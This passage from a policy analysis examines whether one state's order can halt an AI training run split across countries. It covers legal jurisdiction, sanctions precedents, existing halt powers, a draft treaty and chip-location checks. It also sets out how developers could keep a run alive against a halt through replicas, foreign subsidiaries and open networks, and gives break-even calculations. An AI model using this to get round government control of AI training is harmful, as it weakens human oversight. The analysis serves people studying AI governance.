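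Other systems have similar hubs. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a restarted machine rejoins by contacting a central parameter server. Covenant-72B's rented storage and INTELLECT-2's central cluster were also hubs. The cluster would have been much harder to replace than a synchronizer because it did the training itself.

If the developer has split the model's layers into stages at different sites, one site may hold layers that no other site has. In tests by Aljbab and Barrak, losing any stage stopped training. Pluralis kept several copies of each stage, so its run survived hundreds of departures, but Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run needed the company's own nodes. A state could have stopped the run by closing those nodes, but would only have slowed it if it could reach only the contributors.

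Training data can also be unique to a site. Each learner in Decoupled DiLoCo reads its own share of the text, and if one disappears, the others will not see its unread text unless they have copies. Web text is easy to copy. At 4 bytes per token, the 16 trillion tokens of the Llama-sized run take up 64 terabytes, which a 100 Gbps channel can carry in about an hour and a half. The loss would be more serious if the site held medical records or other data that it cannot legally export. Even then, the run would continue, but the model would miss some knowledge.

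Finally, the sites depend on the people who operate them. At the failure rate of Meta's run, 8,000 surviving chips would have an unexpected interruption about every six hours. Software can handle many of these, and Decoupled DiLoCo confines each one to a single learner. But someone has to diagnose unfamiliar faults, replace broken equipment and decide what to do when the loss suddenly rises. If the only engineers who can do this are in the country that issued the order, and they comply, the sites abroad may not keep running for long. Whether the order binds those engineers, and whether it covers their work on foreign sites, are legal questions.

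### Why the model survives

When every site has a full replica, closing one leaves the model intact at the others. In the Llama-sized run with 100 steps between synchronizations, the remaining sites would lose at most 13 minutes of the closed site's work. They would also have their own optimizer states, so they could resume training the model as well as use it.

Later checkpoints would not depend on the closed site either. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the synchronizer leaves failed learners out of a checkpoint. If the whole run later restarts from that checkpoint, a learner that was left out but has since returned copies its state from a healthy one.

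A site holds a complete copy of the model whether it has a tenth of the compute or half, so the number of surviving copies does not depend on how the chips are divided. An order that stops 90% of the chips can therefore prevent the developer from finishing the run on time but still leave it with everything it has trained so far.

That unfinished model may already be valuable. A small site could use its copy to run a shortened version of the final training phase, in which the learning rate falls. Using the model takes even less equipment. At 16 bits each, 400 billion parameters occupy 800 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two servers with eight H100s each.

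A state that closes its own site gains control of only one copy of the model. To prevent any further use of the model, it would have to secure or delete every replica and stored checkpoint, including those abroad.

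## What one state's order can reach, at home and abroad

A state's power over a training run depends on where the machines, the company and its staff are. It also depends on how much the developer needs that state's chips, cloud services and customers.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

*Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation* (Voetelink, 2022) distinguishes a state's legislative jurisdiction, its authority to make rules for people, property or conduct, from its enforcement jurisdiction, its power to compel obedience. International law lets a state make rules for some conduct abroad, but its officials cannot enforce them in another country without that country's consent.

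The United States could forbid an American company to train a certain model at its data center in Norway, for example. It could not send marshals to Norway to switch off the chips, but it could fine the company or prosecute its managers in the United States, and that threat might be enough to make the company comply.

A state needs a genuine connection to conduct abroad in order to regulate it. Voetelink describes five accepted or partly accepted grounds for such a connection. These grounds developed in cases about crime, trade and competition, so the last column of this table is inference.

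| Ground | What it covers | Likely bearing on a halt order |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Conduct and property inside the state, and acts that begin abroad and finish there | Covers the local site |
| Effects | Foreign conduct with substantial, intended economic effects at home | Doubtful, since an unfinished model may have had no effects yet |
| Nationality | Citizens and locally incorporated companies, wherever they act | Covers a company's own sites abroad |
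| Protection of the state | Foreign acts that endanger vital interests, such as espionage or counterfeiting | Possible for a run that threatens national security |
| Universality | Crimes such as piracy and genocide | Does not cover AI training |

The protective ground for jurisdiction is narrow, though it looks the most promising for a training run conducted entirely by foreigners abroad, because the state doesn't have to wait for actual harm. *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (Perlow, 1983) cites an American restatement of the law under which the conduct should also be a generally recognized crime in developed legal systems, which training a large model is not.

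Domestic courts also limit an order's reach abroad. The US Supreme Court presumes that Congress legislates only for American territory, and Voetelink quotes its 2010 ruling: "When a statute gives no clear indication of an extraterritorial application, it has none." A legislature that wants a halt order to cover a company's foreign sites should therefore say so in the statute.

### Machines on the territory

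A state has the most authority over a site within its borders, whoever owns it. Police can enter the building, officials can have the electricity cut off, and a court can order the seizure of chips and stored checkpoints. International law sets few limits on these actions, although a foreign government that owned the machines might claim immunity.

The main limits come from the state's own law. Officials need a statute that authorizes the closure, and the owner may be entitled to compensation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider how the United States might gather privately owned chips into monitored facilities, and point to the government's constitutional power to take private property for public use if it compensates the owner. A temporary halt would take less from the owner than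 a seizure, but the owner of an idle data center worth billions of dollars would probably still sue.

### The company, its officers and its staff

An order directed at the developer can reach much further than one directed at a building. If the company is incorporated in the state, the nationality ground covers its conduct everywhere. A foreign site that the company owns directly is part of the same legal person, so a court can order the company to stop the site and punish the company at home if it doesn't comply. The company carries out the order by instructing its staff or changing its software, so no foreign official has to take part.

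The order can also cover officers and engineers. Voetelink gives two models for the wording. An EU regulation on cyberattacks applies to nationals of member states, whether they are inside or outside the Union, and to companies incorporated under a member state's law. US sanctions usually cover US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organized under US law, and anyone in the country.

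A halt order with the American wording would forbid a US citizen from keeping a training site in Japan running. It would also bind a Japanese engineer who directed that site from California. It would not cover a Japanese engineer who worked in Japan for a Japanese company, so a developer could legally leave that engineer to run the site unless the order also bound the developer.

Even the American engineer in Japan would be hard to punish while abroad. Extradition treaties generally require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and Japan might have no equivalent offense. The United States could still freeze the engineer's assets at home or prosecute the engineer on return. Most employees of a large company would probably not accept that risk for a training run, though a few committed ones might.

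### Foreign subsidiaries

Companies often own foreign data centers through local subsidiaries. A subsidiary is a separate legal person, and under international law it has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, whoever its shareholders are. But the United States has often applied its rules to foreign companies that Americans own or control.

Legal opinion is divided on whether a state may regulate foreign subsidiaries that its companies control. Voetelink considers the practice inconsistent with the nationality ground. Perlow describes a draft American restatement from the early 1980s that accepted jurisdiction over controlled subsidiaries if its use was reasonable. The factors in judging reasonableness included the strength of the links with the regulating state, the expectations of the people affected and the likelihood of conflict with another state's rules. Two trade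 disputes tested the practice when the host country wanted the opposite result.

In the earlier case, described in Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, the French truck maker Berliet ordered trailers and other equipment from Fruehauf-France, a mostly American-owned company, and planned to export them to China. When US authorities began investigating a possible breach of their embargo on China, Fruehauf-France's American owners told it to cancel the contract. Berliet refused to release the company from the contract and threatened to sue.

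The subsidiary's French directors went to a French commercial court. Berliet accounted for 40% of the subsidiary's export business, and the court found that cancellation would expose the subsidiary to damages of more than five million francs. If the subsidiary collapsed, over 600 French employees would lose their jobs. The American directors objected that the court had no authority to interfere in management on behalf of a minority, but the court ordered the company to complete the contract.

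The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the intervention on May 22, 1965, putting the company's survival and its workers' jobs above the wishes of the majority owner. A court-appointed administrator ran the company while it filled the customer's order, and the US Treasury dropped the matter because the American parent no longer controlled the subsidiary. The ruling rested on French company law, so a court could likewise appoint an administrator to keep a data center running without deciding whether a foreign halt order was valid.

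The dispute of 1982 was much larger. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of US companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under license, even if they had signed their contracts before any sanctions existed. The US Commerce Department estimated that the extension affected about 13 licensees and seven subsidiaries.

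Dresser-France, a subsidiary of a Dallas company, had the earliest delivery date. On August 23 the French government issued a requisition order directing it to finish and deliver its compressors. Three days later, Perlow writes, workers loaded them onto a ship under police supervision. The same afternoon, the Commerce Department cut Dresser-France off from all American goods and technical data.

The administration soon narrowed such penalties to oil and gas equipment, partly to spare a struggling British manufacturer. Even so, the US commerce secretary estimated that they would cost each of four European companies between $75 million and $600 million in sales over three years. American companies would lose about $600 million.

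A Dutch court meanwhile ruled on the same sanctions. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had withheld goods it had promised to a French buyer. In its judgment of September 17, 1982, the court in The Hague considered whether nationality, the protective principle or the effects doctrine justified the American rule, according to the published case report, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992). The court found that nationality did not, and it ordered Sensor to honor the contract.

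Reagan lifted the sanctions on November 13, 1982 and announced that the allies had agreed to restrict credit to the Soviet Union. Three hours later France denied having joined the agreement. The European governments had largely prevailed because they controlled the factories and ports and were willing to use their legal powers, but the United States had still been able to penalize European companies heavily for obeying those governments.

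A parent company would find it easier to stop a training site than a factory with finished compressors on the dock. The parent usually supplies the code, holds the passwords and employs the people who manage the run, so the subsidiary may be unable to continue without it. The host government would also have to care enough to intervene to keep the run going. France acted to save jobs and a major export contract, but a government hosting a fifth of someone else's training run might be glad to see it stop.

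### Cloud operators

A cloud operator can suspend a customer's account in any country from its headquarters, so an order to the operator could stop a developer's rented machines abroad even if the developer itself were beyond the state's reach. The best-known test of this kind of remote control involved emails.

In December 2013 a US judge issued a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft staff could retrieve them from the United States, but the company refused, arguing that the warrant could not reach data in Ireland. A federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft in July 2016, finding that Congress had intended the 1986 Stored Communications Act to apply only within the United States.

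The government appealed Microsoft's win under the existing statute to the Supreme Court, but Congress changed the law before the Court ruled. The CLOUD Act of March 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to preserve or disclose data in their possession, custody or control, whether it is inside or outside the country. The Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot the following month.

The CLOUD Act also lets a provider challenge some demands that conflict with foreign law, mainly where the foreign country has an agreement with the United States. A state could use the act to obtain a checkpoint or logs from a foreign data center, if the law covers that kind of data, but would need a different statute to halt the training run.

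Such a statute could follow the same logic and require operators to suspend a named customer on any machines they control, wherever those machines are. The state would also need to know which operators the customer used. Kryś and colleagues judge that work on customer identification rules and workload monitoring is moving too slowly, and they note that no one could see the parts of a divided run together unless cloud providers shared information.

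### Blocking statutes

Some states forbid their companies to obey certain foreign rules. The EU adopted its Blocking Regulation in 1996 in response to US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. European companies may not comply with the foreign laws listed in the regulation and must report how those laws affect them. European courts must not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws, and companies can sue to recover their losses.

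Britain passed a similar act in 1980, which lets the government prohibit compliance with orders from foreign authorities. Canada, Mexico and Australia also have such laws, and China's commerce ministry issued its own rules in January 2021.

A blocking statute could mean that a developer's headquarters is fined for continuing a run while its European subsidiary is penalized for stopping. But the EU's blocking statute applies only to laws listed in its annex. A foreign AI halt law would have to be added first, which might take longer than the training run. When the United States threatened sanctions over the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline, EU members disagreed about the project and could not agree to extend the list.

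Voetelink finds that the EU's blocking regulation has worked less well than the EU hoped and that authorities have applied it only occasionally. Companies often fear losing American business more than they fear a European penalty. A requisition like the one France gave Dresser-France would threaten a halt more than a blocking statute would, because it would compel the local company to carry on. A statute that only forbids obeying the foreign order would leave the company free to stop for commercial reasons.

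### Chips, software and services

US export law applies to American goods and technology even after they leave the country. It also covers foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, and certain products that foreign factories make directly from American technology. Most leading AI chips are American designs, so these rules cover many of the chips in data centers abroad.

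Voetelink doubts that international law supports this reach, since goods have no nationality. Allies have mostly tolerated it, perhaps because foreign buyers consent to the rules when they sign contracts and end-use certificates. But in 1982 the European Community objected even to such contract clauses, calling them a misuse of the freedom of contract.

U.S. export controls cover exporting goods, re-exporting them and transferring them within a country. Running a chip already in a licensed data center is none of these, so the controls offer no obvious way to order a halt. The United States could refuse the site new chips, spare parts, software updates and technical help. This would hurt an operator over months or years, but a training run with a few weeks left might finish on the equipment already there.

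The pipeline sanctions had a similar weakness. The first round, in December 1981, stopped General Electric from shipping turbine rotors to European manufacturers. Perlow judged that this seriously harmed the project but did not end it. Some rotors had already arrived, a French company had a license to make more, and the Soviet Union was reportedly developing its own. An embargo on pipes in the 1960s had led the Soviet Union to build pipe factories, and the Soviet ambassador later thanked an American official for prompting their construction.

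An exporting state could exert more direct control by requiring buyers, as a condition of the export license, to agree before any chips arrived to suspend training on its order and admit inspectors. American arms sales already require foreign governments to allow checks on how they use the equipment. The idea of a halt clause for AI chips is extrapolated from that practice, and the clause would bind only buyers who signed it.

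Export law might also apply to the data that sites exchange. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it abandoned the rule that May. If a future rule covered unfinished models and their updates, an American site might need a license for each synchronization with a site abroad. The government could then cut the American site out of the run by refusing the license, but the foreign sites would still have their copies of the model.

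Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful, because low-communication training lets developers arrange chips differently but does not reduce the number they need. They suggest that regulators also look at networking equipment within servers and at memory speed. These measures limit who can build a large site but do little about one already running.

### Access to the market

A state can also refuse to do business with a developer that ignores its order. According to Voetelink, international law does not oblige a state to let a foreign company trade on its territory, so refusing is often easier to justify than a fine for conduct abroad. A company that loses the American market may also lose far more than a court would make it pay.

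The mere threat of sanctions can work quickly. The Dutch-Swiss company Allseas stopped laying pipe for Nord Stream 2 almost immediately when the United States threatened sanctions, and a Norwegian company that checked the project's quality soon withdrew too. Banks are especially exposed because dollar payments often pass through the United States. ING paid $619 million in 2012 and BNP Paribas $8.97 billion in 2014 to settle cases over transactions that broke US sanctions.

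A developer that hopes to sell its model to American or European customers would have a strong reason to obey either government, even if all its chips were elsewhere. The threat of losing market access is much weaker against a developer that wants the model for its own use, or whose own government pays for it. Few states have a market large enough for the threat to matter, so a small country that hosts one site can't expect to use it to influence the other sites.

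### Which halt powers exist in December 2026

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main American AI laws contain an express power to stop a training run. To stop one, governments would have to apply powers written for other purposes or pass new laws.

The EU comes closest for finished models. Article 93 of the AI Act, as set out in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with its basic duties under the Act, reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme case. The article uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

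The power to restrict concerns "making available on the market". Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines this as supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A model still in training meets neither part of this definition. Article 2 of the Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

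The Commission might argue that pausing further training is a suitable way to reduce the risk from a model already on sale. This reading of the Act is an inference, and a provider would probably contest it in court. The Act is more useful for finding out that a run exists, because providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A run the size of Llama 3.1 would use almost four times that amount.

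In the United States, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block property and transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the country. An American company training a model only at home would fit this requirement poorly. Adding foreign sites or partners would make the run fit better, and could bring it under a power that did not cover it before.

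A blocking order could stop banks, cloud operators and suppliers from dealing with the developer, which might halt the training run even if the order didn't mention it. No president has used the act this way. The act also exempts the exchange of information and informational materials, and federal courts relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A developer would surely argue that the exemption covers model weights and updates.

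Export controls are the other existing federal power. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how fast the government can act, though only against finished models. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor later proposals for emergency shutdown powers had become law by the end of November 2026.

State laws now in force deal mainly with disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It has no equivalent of the "full shutdown" duty in the bill the governor vetoed in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on safety plans and incident reports. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains the general approach, in which a large amount of training compute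 triggers closer scrutiny but is not treated as proof that a model is dangerous.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations that prohibit specified activities or requisition property when an emergency threatens serious harm to people in the country. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them. The act doesn't mention AI, and ministers would have to show that the danger was urgent and existing law inadequate. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed bringing larger data centers under security regulation and letting ministers give operators binding directions to counter cyber threats to national security. Using those directions to halt AI training would require a very broad reading of that purpose.

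The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading developers signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed under it to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor might find a reason to stop a run, but a company that continued would be breaking only a voluntary commitment.

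| Instrument | Status | Use against a training run |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Law | Restricts models on the market; use against training is inference |
| US emergency economic powers | Law | Could block a developer's dealings; inference, untested |
| US export controls | Law | Can cut off supplies; halt clauses in licenses are inference |
| California SB 53 | Law | Reporting only |
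| New York RAISE Act | Law, effective January 2027 | Reporting only |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Law | Could prohibit training temporarily; inference |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Proposal of November 2025 | Directions against cyber threats |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal | Finished systems |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No binding power |

### What needs other states

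A state that cannot reach the company or its suppliers needs help from the governments that host the other sites. In the simplest arrangement, each government orders the site on its own territory to close at an agreed time. No state then has to enforce its law abroad, and the developer has no chance to move work between sites. But each government needs the power under its own law to issue such an order, and few clearly have it.

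A state can ask another to act on its behalf under a mutual assistance treaty, but existing treaties mostly help police and prosecutors obtain evidence, and agreements under the CLOUD Act likewise concern data. Investigators could use them to trace a training run or copy its records. A request to shut down a lawful data center would usually fall outside them, and courts in many countries refuse to enforce another state's penal or regulatory orders. States would need new agreements that require them to carry out each other's halt orders.

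Governments would also need to know where the chips are. National authorities hold some of this information in export licenses and company filings, but no international register combines it. A shared register could list each large cluster's location, owner and chips, so governments planning parallel orders could check that they covered every declared site. It would need regular updates, because owners sell and move chips.

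Location verification could check the entries. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key stored in the hardware. The server measures how long the reply takes. Given the speed of signals in fiber,

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Using several servers can narrow the area, but the result may not identify the country if the chip is near a border. The method works only if the key stays inside the chip, and it doesn't show what the chip is computing.

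The technique is available in an early form. Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from such delays. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. A voluntary tool from the manufacturer is still far from a system that rival governments would trust.

Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combine these measures in their draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition with a joint technical body, and each member would enforce the following limits within its own jurisdiction:

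| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from specific exceptions |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited, apart from specific exceptions |

The Llama-sized example would exceed the main limit 38 times over. Covenant-72B, the largest known run over the internet, would fall in the monitored range. The draft defines a training run by what the computation does and doesn't mention location, so splitting a run among countries should not lower the amount of computation counted.

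The treaty's definition of a cluster would also cover training runs spread across several sites. Members would have to declare any set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s if the chips are in one place, have links of over 25 Gbps between machines, or work together over a network. The last condition matters most for low-communication training, because the three sites in the Llama-sized example could synchronize over much slower links. Even so, each of those sites would exceed the threshold by itself, with 250 times as many chips.

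Within 120 days, members would move all such clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers where available, and connections. They would update it at least every 90 days. Anyone transferring chips, even within a country, would normally have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. This would also slow an attempt to assemble a replacement site after a halt.

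Under the draft, a member that discovers a run above the limits must report and stop it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. The technical body can also order a pause in a monitored run, or in a whole class of runs, if the model shows worrying abilities or behavior. Every member hosting a site would then have to carry out that order. However, either the United States or China could veto the technical body's decision, so the system would work poorly against a run that one of them wanted to protect.

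Treaty members would deny chips to non-member countries and could impose sanctions on them. As a last resort, members could take stronger action to disrupt dangerous development. These measures are meant to deal with a state that shelters a developer, but they could also lead to serious international conflict.

No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. They call their numbers best guesses and propose building up to the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency measures. Verification would at first require inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips. They estimate that hardware that could reliably report its own use might take another two to five years to develop, and more time to install. Owners of existing chips could avoid some remote checks by not updating the chips' built-in software, which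 is one reason the draft requires finding the chips first.

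## Whether a halt order stops the run: four cases compared with relocation

A halt order can end a training run or barely slow it, depending on who owns the machines and who directs them. The four cases below all use the example of a run that would take 93 days on 12,000 H100 chips at a single site, but is divided equally among three countries. Suppose dividing the run adds 10% to the chip time it needs, which extends it to 102 days. One of the countries then orders a halt on day 45. If the order removes a third of the chips, the remaining 57 days of work take 86 days, and the run ends on day 131, 29 days late.

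### One company with its own sites

A company incorporated in the country that issues the order has to stop all three sites, provided the law clearly covers its conduct abroad. The delay lasts as long as the order does. Every site keeps a full copy of the model, but the company would break the law by training it further. The order is weakest where a foreign subsidiary owns a site and the host government wants the run to continue, as France wanted Dresser's compressors delivered in 1982.

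The US directive against Anthropic in June 2026 suggests another way to stop work at sites abroad. Perez notes that its ban on foreign nationals included the company's own employees. A similar order covering an unfinished model could bar foreign engineers at an overseas site from working on it, even if it didn't mention training. This is an inference, and the legal footing of such an order is unclear because the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. An executive order signed a week earlier says that one of its sections does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing new models.

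Congress could provide a clearer power. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants shutdown powers passed before the newly elected Congress takes office. But the bill is written for finished systems, so Congress would have to extend it to training.

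A company based elsewhere has to close only the site in the ordering country, and it can tell the other two to continue. They can do so with Decoupled DiLoCo, but ordinary training stops when a site disappears. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports a simulation of 2.4 million unreliable chips in which elastic ordinary training ran 42% of the time, a system with two learners ran 80% of the time, and a system with four or more learners ran 99% of the time.

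A company that uses such a method would lose about a month in the example. If four fifths of its chips were in the ordering country, the remaining fifth would need 287 days to finish, and the run would end around day 332, more than seven months late. A foreign developer that gets most of its computing power from American data centers is therefore vulnerable to an American order even if the order binds only those sites.

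### A company that rents its sites

A developer that rents computing power doesn't control the hardware, so an operator in the ordering country has to disconnect the developer there, whether or not the developer is willing to stop. If that operator is based in the ordering country and also runs one of the foreign sites, an order could stop both sites. The remaining site would then finish on day 217, 115 days late. If one operator runs all three sites, a single order could stop the whole run.

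This requires a law that tells operators to suspend a customer on machines abroad, and no such law exists yet. Perez proposes something close to it for AI agents. His reform would give authorities emergency power to order interruptions at the infrastructure level, and would impose a duty to maintain the capacity to stop a system at each point where someone can halt it. Applied to training, the emergency power would reach cloud operators directly, and the duty would require each rented site to have a working means of suspension.

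American operators would be the most useful to a government with this power. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index from a Washington think tank, tracks more than 170 AI projects that countries describe as sovereign. More than three fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve a US company, so about half of the projects have an American partner. Washington's leverage depends on what the partner does, because an operator can disconnect a customer, while a chip supplier can only withhold later deliveries. Reliance on foreign partners is also decreasing, as the share of projects that disclose none rose from 31% to 37% after the index came out in April 2026.

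Copies of the model remain with any operator the order doesn't reach. The developer can also look for a new operator, which is usually quicker than building a data center. But operators have other customers and governments to consider, and one that fears losing American business might drop the developer even without an order.

### A consortium of national bodies

In a run like the one Project Tapestry intends, each institution has to obey only its own government. With three equal members, a halt order from one member's government would remove a third of the chips and delay the run by 29 days. With five equal members, it would remove a fifth of the chips and delay the run by 14 days, to day 117.

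The Project Tapestry consortium designed its system so that members could keep working if they split from the others. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) calls this principle "anti-capture". Christopher Nguyễn, one of the workshop's organizers, wanted to guarantee "through the architecture and not just policy" that nobody could take away what a member had built with the group. Each member trains the shared model on its own machines and returns updates, which the consortium reviews before adding them to the shared version. The AI Alliance also lists a right to exit and the ability to operate independently among the needs the project is meant to meet. These protections were a response to companies that change their strategy, but they would work just as well against a foreign halt order.

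The weakest point is the center that combines the updates. The AI Alliance plans to host the organization through its own nonprofit structure, so the country where that nonprofit is incorporated could order it to stop combining updates. Members could still train alone from the latest shared version, as Tapestry's sites did when a partner disconnected, but their models would diverge until the members agreed on another institution to combine updates. That could take longer than starting a new server, since members would have to settle who reviews contributions and whose rules apply.

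The design also keeps a history of contributions and lets the consortium reverse individual updates. A government that halts its own institution might ask the others to remove what that institution added. They could subtract those updates, but later training would already have built on them, so part of their effect would probably remain.

A government can easily stop its own national body from taking part. BharatGen, for example, depends on public funding and national computing facilities, so India could withdraw it from the run without a new AI law. If every government involved wanted to end the run, each could withdraw its own body. The run is hard to stop only while some of them want it to continue, and a government is more likely to protect an official project than machines rented by a private company.

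### An open network without a coordinator

If a state orders participants on its territory to disconnect, and they provide a third of an open network's computing power, the network continues with the remaining two thirds. According to Pluralis Research's documentation, when a machine in its system disconnects while others are averaging their results, the others exclude it for that round, keep whatever they have already received, record the failure and continue without retrying.

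*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, by Alexander Long of Pluralis, says that to end such a run, all participants would have to withdraw their machines within a short time, because the model survives as long as enough machines remain to hold it. If the network rewards participants with a share in the model, they lose money by leaving, and newcomers have a reason to replace them. As an emergency measure, the paper considers having outsiders join the run and deliberately send it bad gradients. That would be expensive, and it would fail if the network could check every contribution with little computation. Cutting communication lines might then be the only remaining option.

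Long argues that such networks would still lower the overall risk from advanced AI, because their training methods and data would be public, smaller countries could take part, and developers would have less reason to race one another. These may be real benefits, but none helps a government stop a run it considers dangerous. Public training plans would at least let the government see what was happening.

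An open network might also be slow, which would give governments more time. If 10,000 nodes need six times the compute, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, the example run would take 558 days on machines with the same total speed. Losing a third of those machines on day 45 would add 257 days, so other governments would have more than two years to act. No run has yet worked without any coordinator.

### The four verdicts

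| Run | Who must obey | What stops | What survives | Delay in the example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own sites, company under the ordering state's law | The company, its officers and staff | All sites, if the law covers conduct abroad | Copies the company may not train further | As long as the order lasts | Stops, unless a host government intervenes |
| Own sites, foreign company | The local site | One third | Full model at two sites | 29 days | Slows |
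| Rented sites | Operators within the state's reach | One third to everything | Copies at other operators | 29 days, 115 days or indefinite | Depends on who operates the sites |
| Consortium | The local institution | One third | Full model at the other members | 29 days | Slows, unless governments act together |
| Open network | Participants in the country | Their share of the machines | The model on the remaining machines | 29 days or more for one third | Slows, but no single state can stop it |

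These verdicts assume that the other sites have all the data, code and staff they need, and that the order lasts until the run ends. The order may have more effect if the halted site holds something the others lack, and less if the developer quickly finds replacement chips.

### Spreading compared with relocation

A developer could instead train at one site and move the run abroad after an order. If the new site has equal capacity, the run ends on day 93 + R, where R is the number of days the move adds, including time spent repeating work because the surviving checkpoint is old. The divided run ends on day 131, so it finishes sooner only if R is more than about 38 days.

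The same comparison works for other assumptions. If the order comes on day d and stops a share s of the chips, and the efficiency cost is c, the two runs finish together when

R = d + (93 × c − d) / (1 − s) − 93

In the example, this is 45 + (102.3 − 45) / (2/3) − 93, or about 38 days. The table gives the break-even value of R for other efficiency costs and shares, with the order still on day 45:

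| Share of chips stopped | No efficiency cost | 10% more chip time | 40% more chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 12 days | 24 days | 59 days |
| One third | 24 days | 38 days | 80 days |
| One half | 48 days | 67 days | 122 days |
| Three quarters | 144 days | 181 days | 293 days |

Within these ranges, the share of chips in the country that orders the halt matters more than the efficiency loss. Spreading the run across countries helps little if three quarters of the chips are in the country most likely to order a halt, because moving the whole run would be faster unless the move took about half a year.

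The timing of the order also matters, because a divided run loses more time to an early order, while a relocated run at equal capacity loses the same R days whenever the order comes. With the other assumptions unchanged, the break-even pause is 55 days for an order on day 10 and 20 days for one on day 80. An order between days 93 and 102 would come too late to affect the single-site run but would still affect the divided one.

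How long a move takes depends mainly on finding chips. Copying the checkpoint and training text takes hours over a fast line. A developer that already has 12,000 chips abroad could clear them of other work and perhaps resume within days or weeks. A developer that had to build a site would probably wait years. Epoch AI reports that US requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Some companies avoid part of that wait by generating their own power, and connections may be faster in other countries.

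The new site may also be smaller. With 8,000 chips, the relocated run would end on day 117 + R, so it would finish before the divided run only if the move took less than 14 days. With 6,000 chips, it would end on day 141 + R, which is after the divided run even if the move took no time.

A developer with a divided run can also look for replacement chips, and it needs only 4,000. Training continues at two thirds speed during the search, so each day of searching delays the run by a third of a day. If the search takes R days, the run ends on about day 102 + R/3. If both developers take equally long to find chips, the divided run finishes first when the search lasts more than 14 days.

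These comparisons all assume that an order comes. If none does, the divided run still takes nine days longer, and the developer has had to secure foreign chips in advance. Suppose an order on day 45 has probability p. Spreading then gives the earlier finish on average only if R exceeds

29 + 9.3 / p

For a 50% chance of an order, that is 47 days. For a 10% chance, it is 122 days.

Spreading also gives more governments the chance to order a halt. If each of three governments independently has a 10% chance of halting its site, there is a 27% chance that at least one will, compared with 10% for a run in one country. Suppose all orders come on day 45. Leaving out the one-in-a-thousand chance that all three governments act, spreading gives the earlier average finish only if relocation would delay the run by more than about six months. Governments would probably respond to the same evidence, so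 their decisions would not be independent. Several sites would then be more likely to close at once, which is where spreading works worst.

A developer may care more about whether the run finishes at all than about its average finish date. Relocation can fail completely if the state seizes the only recent checkpoint, or if no other country has enough free chips. Keeping 12,000 chips idle abroad would prevent the shortage but double the hardware, while spreading the run across countries needs only about 10% more chip time. Spreading therefore works as insurance for a developer that expects a halt and can't count on finding a large site later. Neither spreading nor relocation helps a company that has to obey the order everywhere.

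### The policy dispute

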